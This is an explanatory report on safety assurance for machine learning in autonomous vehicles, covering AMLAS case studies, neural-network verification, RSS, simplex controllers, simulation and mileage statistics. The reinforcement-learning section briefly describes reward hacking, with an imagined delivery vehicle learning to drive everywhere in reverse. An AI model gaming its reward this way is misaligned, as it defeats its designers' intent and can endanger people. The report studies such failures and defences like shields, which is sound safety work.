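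The team added the second network because of its hazard analysis. Failing to brake for a pedestrian could kill them, but SMIRK only assists a human driver, who can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a person can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The second network is an out-of-distribution detector, which looks for input unlike the training data. It compresses the image to 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct it from them. Because the network was trained mainly on pedestrians, it should reconstruct them well and other objects badly, so SMIRK rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. SMIRK then ignores the rejected object for the rest of the encounter, even if it is a pedestrian rejected by mistake.

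The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, varying their speed, direction and distance, and another 100 scenarios with shapes such as cones and cubes. They trained the model on three of the figures and kept three others for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out the verification, with these results:

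| Requirement | Without the second network | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% (or 3%) of five-frame sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The second network cut false detections from 330 to 23, which was within the limit, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Many of the 330 false detections were real children, for whom braking would have been right. They were counted as false because their boxes fitted badly, with the overlap between the detected box and the correct one making up less than half of the total area the two covered. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on the driver, and the same figures would be much harder to defend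 in a driverless car.

The additional misses were also concentrated on one figure. Of the 2,762 over all distances, 2,546 involved the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. Borg and colleagues single out the child as the hardest case, which is true at long range. The second network probably treated the worker as an anomaly because his clothes were unlike anything in the training images. If so, a safeguard meant to reject unfamiliar objects also endangered people who looked different from those in the training images.

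The last requirement in the table has two limits because its text allows 1% of sequences to fail and the table of results allows 3%. With the second network on, SMIRK meets only the looser limit, although the verification team concluded that it met every requirement. The 93% threshold also has a weak basis, because Borg and colleagues took it from an example in AMLAS and confirmed that it worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury.

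The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, occurred at least once. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for every pedestrian at the first possible moment, but it still hit two of them. In one case, a person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The learned component worked correctly, but the car had too little room to stop, and braking barely reduced the speed of the impact.

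Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulator shows only scripted objects, and its background hardly varies apart from moving clouds, so the model was exposed to very few things that might be mistaken for a person on a real road. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The second network was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, which made it harder to trace who had contributed what. But the project showed how much work AMLAS involves, since even one pedestrian on an empty road required 34 separate documents, datasets and other items.

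### Learning by trial and error

Supervised learning needs examples with correct answers. For some tasks, such as steering a robot around obstacles, nobody can give the correct action for every moment. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns a high total reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

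The biggest change is in Stage 3. The developers have no labelled datasets to collect, so they write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and they keep the verification plan from the people who train the agent. The four data criteria apply mainly to the simulator. It must reproduce real physics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and generate sensor readings like those of the real machine (relevance), while the training plan must make the agent explore widely enough (balance). The requirements also change, because it is hard to say whether a single turn of the wheels is safe. The developers must judge whole sequences of actions, so their requirements for the agent look much like those for the entire vehicle.

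Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage the goods, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The agent receives 48 sensor readings and sets the speed of each wheel. It gains reward for getting closer to the destination and loses reward for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle.

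| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues would therefore go back to Stage 3. Random starting positions had made close starts too rare to affect the overall figures, which is a good argument for having a separate team look for weaknesses.

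The general results are less reassuring than they appear. In 500 missions, chance can easily shift the success rate by two percentage points, so 60.8% is weak evidence that the true rate is above 60%. Chance could also explain why the rate in the harder test, 57.6%, was below 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team checked only averages, and an average of 15.51 could include many missions that went well over the limit.

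A reinforcement learning agent can also earn a high reward in a way its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine that the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. A rising reward during training would not reveal this, so someone must anticipate the unwanted behaviour and the verification team must measure it directly. One remedy is a shield, a separate mechanism that replaces a dangerous action with one already known to be safe.

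Imrie and colleagues treat the simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle's world, so their example does not test the gap between simulation and reality. On a real floor, a wheel might slip or a sensor reading might arrive late, and a policy that depended on precise movement could fail. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### Models that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written or spoken instructions and produce both driving actions and explanations in ordinary language. Taking instructions creates a hazard that a single-task component such as a pedestrian detector doesn't have. The car might obey a passenger who tells it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

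Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose two argument patterns. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. To fill in the patterns, the developer considers nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and works out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Yu and colleagues also add "safe events" to the usual hazard analysis, which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

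They apply the patterns to SimLingo, an experimental driving system with a camera as its sensor. The top-level claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is CARLA, a driving simulator, so the argument doesn't cover driving on public roads. The list of situations is also much shorter than the list of things a passenger might say. "Follow that ambulance" could involve overtaking, speeding and passing a red light within a minute, and whether each is dangerous depends on the traffic. The procedure also has developers write the claims before looking for evidence in the system's existing documentation, so they might settle for the available evidence when a claim needs a new test.

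Yu and colleagues also mention AMLAS-r, a variant of AMLAS concerned with reliability. A component's reliability is how consistently it does what its specification requires. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability from safety, which depends on the system that contains the component, its role there, the environment and the hazards. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand is not equally safe on a motorway and outside a school, even though its reliability is the same in both places.

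General-purpose models are hard to assure for the same reason. A large language model, or a vision-language-action model built on one, can do many things its developers never listed. Without a fixed role for the model, developers have no system requirements to allocate in Stage 1 and nothing definite to measure in Stage 2. Paterson and colleagues note that their work mainly concerns traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not generative models.

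A carmaker could avoid part of the problem by giving the model a narrow task, such as choosing between "wait" and "enter" at a roundabout, and limiting the safety argument to that task. This would make the first two stages workable again, but the third would remain difficult. If another company trained the model on huge collections of text and images, the carmaker may be unable to show that the data were relevant or balanced. It may also not know whether the training data included its verification images, which would weaken Stage 5 as well.

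The argument must then rely more on newly made tests and on the rest of the car, such as the radar-based monitor used at the roundabout. It would also need to fit into a safety case for the whole system, which the BIG argument described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* is meant to make possible. But a model restricted to choosing between waiting and entering has lost most of the flexibility that made it attractive, and a smaller model trained for that decision would be easier to assure.

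## What can formal proof and simulation show about autonomous behaviour?

A test team can try only a tiny share of the situations the car could meet, however many cyclists it sends around the roundabout. Formal verification avoids this limit by proving that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property in every case the model allows. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, the developer must then show that the property captures the safety requirement and that the model is close enough to the real system. Simulation can cover many more cases than a test track, but it also depends on a model.

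### Checking every decision of an agent

Proof is easiest when a readable program makes the decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes that a "belief-desire-intention" agent should make a robot's high-level decisions, and that neural networks should do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects. The agent's beliefs are statements in its memory, such as "there is a road user ahead". Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers write plans that determine what the agent does when it holds particular beliefs.

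Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed such an agent to follow three rules from the UK Highway Code about entering a junction. They then used model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible behaviour, to test properties such as this one (in simplified notation):

□ (enter → ¬B road user)

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", ¬ "not" and B "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the car enters the junction, it does not believe that a cyclist or other road user is there.

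The checker runs the agent's program from its starting state. Where the surroundings could supply different information, such as "road user" or "no road user", the checker follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the other. It also abandons a branch when it reaches a state it has already examined, so a finite search can cover a car that might wait any number of times. If a branch breaks the property, the checker reports the steps that led there. In this case, the search took six seconds and found 703 different states and no violation. The checker examined the agent's actual program. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) describes this as important for certification, because a separate model might differ from the code in the vehicle.

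Now suppose the camera misses a cyclist. The agent has no belief that a road user is there, so it enters the junction and hits the cyclist, and the property still holds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They prove that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, which is weaker than proving that nothing bad ever happens but requires no model of the street. They work out from the program which perceptions the agent can receive, and the checker tries every combination. This can require a lot of computation, because ten yes-or-no perceptions have 1,024 combinations, and more than a billion over three successive moments. Alves and colleagues kept their junction to a 9 × 9 grid for this reason, and left out speed, steering and collision avoidance.

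A proof can cover an autonomous system's surroundings if the model includes them. Alves and colleagues also modelled the junction and its road users, and proved that the car never enters while someone is crossing. But the proof holds only for the modelled road users, and the researchers had to invent time limits for actions such as waiting because the Highway Code doesn't give any. Dennis and colleagues object that such assumptions can end up deep inside a model, where the people relying on the proof may never see them.

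The property itself can also be wrong. The formula above allows the car to enter without looking, since it would then have no belief about road users. Another property, from Alves and colleagues, is meant to require a belief that there is a safe gap and no road user. But the printed formula lacks a bracket, and on the usual reading of "and" and "or" it would sometimes accept a belief in a safe gap alone. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified that an agent facing an unavoidable collision chooses the obstacle that would do least damage to the vehicle. Their simulated world contained only static obstacles. On a real street, the agent could still be proved to follow this rule, even though the rule would favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall.

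### Proofs about neural networks

The agent's beliefs about cyclists come from a neural network, so the next step is to prove something about the network. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Let *x*₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class *c*, and let *f*ₖ(*x*) be its score for class *k* on image *x*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ within ε if

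*f*꜀(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other class *k* and every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The last condition is that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, which is often set to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. Nobody can test them all, so verifiers calculate bounds on the scores instead.

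Suppose a toy network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The right answer beats the wrong one by a margin of 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation shows only that the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that the right answer always wins. This bound is too low because the two neurons can never both output 1. A better method bounds each neuron with a straight line. The first output is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and the second is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every *x*, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the right answer always wins.

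In a large network, even the straight lines are often too loose. The verifier then uses "branch and bound", which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe as the basis of the best current tools. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and calculates tighter bounds for each case separately. It continues splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once, but the number of cases can double with every split, so 40 splits could produce a trillion. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers therefore rely heavily on heuristics to keep the search small. If time runs out, the developer does not find out whether the network is robust.

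An annual competition gives an idea of the current scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list these networks among the test problems:

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
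| Classifiers for small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, a classifier for full-sized photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Researchers, including some of the competing teams, proposed these problems, and the tools do not necessarily solve them. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. The transformers, a type of network common in recent AI, were kept shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. All four entries are the same size as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), although the number of ranked tools rose from seven to thirteen.

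Other kinds of proof are harder still. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks exactly against arbitrary changes to a few inputs, but the largest networks it was tested on have thousands of neurons. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between handling large networks and guaranteeing a definite answer. Akinwande and colleagues analyse a network together with the vehicle it steers, over many time steps, and report that the best existing tools for this cannot yet handle networks as large as those used in autonomous systems.

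The verifier can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards only 10 for a correct one. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers while the deployed network uses approximate ones.

Even a correct proof of local robustness covers very little of what happens on a road. If a cyclist moves one pixel to the left, many pixel values change by far more than 1/255, so a proof about one video frame doesn't cover the next. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a more meaningful range of inputs. It connects an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance as the distance and surroundings vary. This is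 closer to a real safety requirement, but the proof would cover only the images the generator can produce.

### Driving rules with provable consequences

Developers can also choose driving rules that make a proof easy. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their minimum following distance is

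*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The front car brakes suddenly, at no more than *B*. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

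Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The required distance is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds at this speed. If the rear car keeps this distance, and brakes as assumed whenever the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the car in front.

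The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car can brake as hard as the front car (*b* = 8) | 13 m |
| Front car brakes harder (*B* = 10) | 45 m |
| Response takes one second | 57 m |
| Rear car brakes more weakly on a wet road (*b* = 3) | 59 m |
| Front car hits a wall and stops instantly | 65 m |

A developer could assume the worst in every row, but the car would then leave such a large gap that other drivers would keep moving into it. Each time, the car would be too close through no fault of its own. RSS can only specify how it should respond, and the car might still be unable to avoid a collision if the new vehicle braked at once. The rules are meant to stop a car from causing accidents, which is why the name includes "responsibility", but they cannot prevent every accident that others cause. The formula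 also takes the speeds and the gap as given, although in practice they come from sensors and often from learned components.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A planner that has learned to drive may be too complicated to verify. The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves such a controller in charge most of the time but adds a simple, verified controller and a switch between them. The radar-based monitor at the roundabout is similar. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, also recommends safety monitors built with traditional techniques to limit what an AI component can do.

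The argument depends on a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The developer must prove that none of these states is unsafe and that the system stays among them once the simple controller takes over. The developer must also prove that the switch acts early enough. Whatever the complex controller does before the next check, the system must still be in a recoverable state at that check. If the developer can't guarantee this from the current state, the switch must hand control to the simple controller immediately.

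If the warehouse robot is moving towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs one metre to stop. But a switch that acted only at one metre could be too late. If the switch checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared between checks, the robot could cover 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 1.10 metres to stop, so the switch must act at 1.31 metres, plus an allowance for sensor error. This is the RSS formula with a stationary object in front. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the distance rises to about 3 metres.

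The proof needs only physical limits on the complex controller, such as its maximum acceleration, so the developer could retrain that controller every week without repeating the proof. But the simple controller must have a safe action available. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, whereas at the roundabout it could leave the car in the cyclist's path. The developer must also decide when to return control to the complex controller, so that the two don't alternate rapidly. The switch also needs reliable information. If it relies on the same camera and network as the complex controller, it won't respond to a cyclist they fail to detect.

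### Searching for failures in simulation

None of these proofs covers the whole car, with its real software, in realistic traffic, but simulation can, at least approximately. Engineers usually start with a general scenario, such as "the car enters a roundabout while a cyclist approaches", which they can take from the hazard analysis, accident reports or recordings of traffic. They then choose what can vary, such as the cyclist's speed, the height of the sun or the position of a van. Each set of values gives one specific scenario to run.

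Simulating every combination of values is also impractical. Six quantities with ten values each make a million scenarios, which would take almost two years on a single computer at one minute each. Testing every pair of values, as the SMIRK team did, needs far fewer runs but can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. Another approach is to measure how close each run came to an accident, for example by the smallest gap between car and cyclist, and use an optimisation program to search for values that make the gap smaller. This can find rare failures quickly, but it doesn't show how often they would happen, because the search is directed towards the most dangerous scenarios.

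Engineers can estimate a collision rate by importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct for the difference. Suppose they simulate low sun together with a hidden cyclist 1,000 times as often as it really occurs. If 20 of 10,000 runs end in a collision, all under these conditions, each counts as a thousandth of a collision, and the estimated rate is two per million runs. The correction is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of how common those conditions are on real roads. Whether such figures, or millions of real miles, can justify confidence is a separate statistical question.

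### Agreement between simulation and reality

A simulator can misrepresent what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves or how other people behave. Engineers can check the sensor and vehicle models separately, for example by comparing a detector's miss rate on real and simulated images, or the vehicle's real and simulated stopping distances. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest "in-the-loop" simulation, in which real components supply some of the data.

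To check a simulation of the whole system, engineers can run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. Overall agreement between the two can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 scenarios end in failure in the simulator and 10 on the track, but only four scenarios fail in both. The failure rates match and the outcomes agree in 88 scenarios, yet the simulator missed six of the ten track failures. Engineers should therefore compare results scenario by scenario, especially the failures. This comparison is hardest for the rarest and most dangerous scenarios, where simulation is most useful and track tests are least practical.

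Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, made a related comparison between a mathematical model and a simulator. They wanted to include perception errors in model checking and so obtain a probability of collision, not just a statement about beliefs. In the CARLA simulator, they drove a car towards a stationary Toyota 500 times at 6 metres per second and recorded how often a neural network detected the Toyota at each distance, which gave 181,000 data points. From these they built a model that predicts a range for the probability of stopping in time.

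They then tested the emergency braking in another 500 simulated runs, with the car starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, so the simulator's true collision rate was probably between 62% and 70%. The model's predicted range contained this whole interval at every level of detail the researchers tried. The ranges from an earlier method, which ignored the uncertainty in the detection data, never did. This is good evidence that the uncertainty matters. But a very wide range would always pass such a test, and the researchers acknowledge that, in a parallel experiment with an artificial detector, their ranges became quite wide when the model was coarse. No part of the study took place on a road, so it also leaves open whether a real car would crash as often as the simulated one.

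### What the rest of the safety case must supply

Each method leaves a claim that developers must support with other evidence. At the roundabout, these would be the main ones:

| Method | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|
| Model checking of the agent | When a cyclist is near, the agent believes it |
| Neural-network verification | The variations covered by the proof include those the camera will meet |
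| RSS | Braking, response times and measurements stay within the assumed limits |
| Simplex architecture | The switch detects danger in time, and the simple controller has a safe action available |
| Simulation | Simulated sensors, vehicles and people fail and behave like real ones in the ways that matter |

Developers should not treat these claims as independent. If low sun hides the cyclist from the camera, the agent forms no belief about the cyclist, RSS has no distance to calculate, and a switch that uses the same camera does not act. If the simulator also renders glare poorly, the developers may not discover the problem until the car is on the road.

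## How much safe operation is needed before the numbers justify confidence?

Since some faults appear only in real traffic, a developer needs a record of real driving as well as proofs and simulations. But even a long record without a death may be weak evidence of safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A car several times more dangerous than a human driver could cover ten million miles without killing anyone.

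### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal accident in every mile, independently of every other mile. It then has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or almost exactly *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, of driving *n* miles without one. If this probability is 5% or less, a clean record over *n* miles gives 95% confidence, in the classical statistical sense, that the car's true rate is below *p*. Setting *e*⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives *np* = 3.00, so

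*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

For the American death rate of 2013, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock give this figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, and concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars. The distance depends on the year chosen for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would require between 214 million and 272 million miles.

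Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, covered about 51 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would take 16 months to cover 275 million miles. But these taxis were already serving the public, and if they were only as safe as the average American driver, about three people would die in accidents over that distance.

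If the test is to drive 275 million miles without a death, "95% confidence" means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass only one time in 20. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safer than people. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would have a 26% chance of failing. Detecting a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that developers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one.

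One death raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles, because the developer must now show that a car with rate *p* would be unlikely to have one death or none. A second death raises it to about 578 million. If the developer extends the test after each death, an unsafe car gets several chances to pass, so its overall chance of passing is more than 5%.

This calculation assumes that the car doesn't change, so strictly, a software update resets the count to zero. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, each version would cover only about 51 million miles at the company's recent pace, short of the 275 million needed. To count the earlier miles, the developer needs some reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

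The assumption that miles are independent is also doubtful, since a car may drive the same streets in the same weather for weeks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this independence. One odd result is that some failures can allow confidence to keep rising towards certainty, probably because failures, unlike a clean record, give information about whether failures come in clusters.

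### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A developer with a good safety case knows more. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can express this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates and update it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for a new car, and when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the initial distribution the assessor picks.

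Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor only for a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the road-test results are taken into account.

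For a clean record, this worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ the car has a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. With probability 1 − θ its rate is just above *p*, the limit the developer wants to prove. Such a car is unsafe by the chosen standard, but it is also the unsafe car most likely to drive a long way without a failure. After *n* failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is therefore at least

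θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

provided that *p* is higher than ε. This is a probability that the claim is true, unlike classical confidence. For *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and a goal ten times safer than human drivers (ε = *p*/10), the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Miles without a death to reach 95% | Confidence after 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
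| 10% | 524 million | 62% |
| 50% | 300 million | 94% |
| 80% | 159 million | 98% |
| 90% | 76 million | 99% |

So the same 275 million miles can leave one assessor nearly certain and another with serious doubts. The goal matters much less than the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and with θ = 0.9 their calculation requires 69 million miles, slightly fewer than the 76 million calculated here. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to think the car might be better than ε.

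A single death greatly increases the mileage required. With θ = 0.9, the requirement rises from 76 million miles to about 1.6 billion if the assessor assumes, as Zhao and colleagues do, that the true rate could be as low as one death in a quadrillion miles. In the worst case, every car that meets the goal is then almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. If the assessor can justify a higher minimum rate, such as one death in ten billion miles, the requirement falls to about 500 million miles. This minimum has no effect if there are no deaths, but after one death it can change the requirement threefold.

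### Where prior confidence could come from

θ has to come from the rest of the safety case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a longer version of the same work, suggests starting with experience of similar systems. If engineers verified earlier safety subsystems in the same way, what fraction of them proved free of dangerous faults after long use? The assessor would lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation. The argument is most convincing for a car with a simple safety channel that uses no machine learning, such as the verified controller in a simplex architecture.

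It is still very hard to justify a figure like 90%. Few driverless cars have enough history to serve as the comparison group, and showing by driving alone that even one of them had met the goal of *p*/10 would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Confidence in the braking controller also doesn't extend to the whole car, which might never detect the cyclist it should brake for. Zhao and colleagues say that supporting strong enough prior beliefs is an unsolved problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post of December 2025, one of the researchers behind the method repeats that strong claims remain hard to prove, but considers the method more realistic than ignoring everything except mileage, since nobody would develop a car without taking precautions.

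With the same approach, an assessor can also count part of the driving done before a change. The assessor states a further confidence, φ, that the new version or the new city is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They want to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios, and they set φ at 90% because dangerous conditions are rarer in summer. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't reduce the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The software stays the same in their example, and they leave updates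 to future work, although the 2020 paper uses a similar model for a new software version.

A developer can also build confidence gradually, starting with limited operation and using each period of safe driving to justify the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping". Bootstrapping limits the number of people exposed to risk while the evidence is weakest, but the initial decision to put cars on the road still depends on θ.

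### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the most public evidence. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% Poisson intervals below are calculated from the rounded counts. They are somewhat too narrow because they exclude uncertainty in the human figures.

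| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
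| Injury: vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury: one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include crashes in which a human driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent. The overall reduction in injury crashes has been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo researchers that found an 80% reduction over only 7.1 million miles.

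All of these comparisons come from the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent one in July 2026 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies filed with the federal road safety regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with an interval of about 60% to 76% on the same assumptions as above. The reduction for injury crashes is 81%.

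The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes an ordinary driver would report. They examined 736 crashes from all companies and considered only 22% serious enough. But even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% below the human rate. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so this evidence is of little use for judging driverless cars in general.

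### Which human drivers, on which roads?

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. This is partly because IIHS also counts crashes without injuries and its data end in 2024. The choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, higher than the IIHS average of 4.06 for *all* police-reportable crashes in its four cities.

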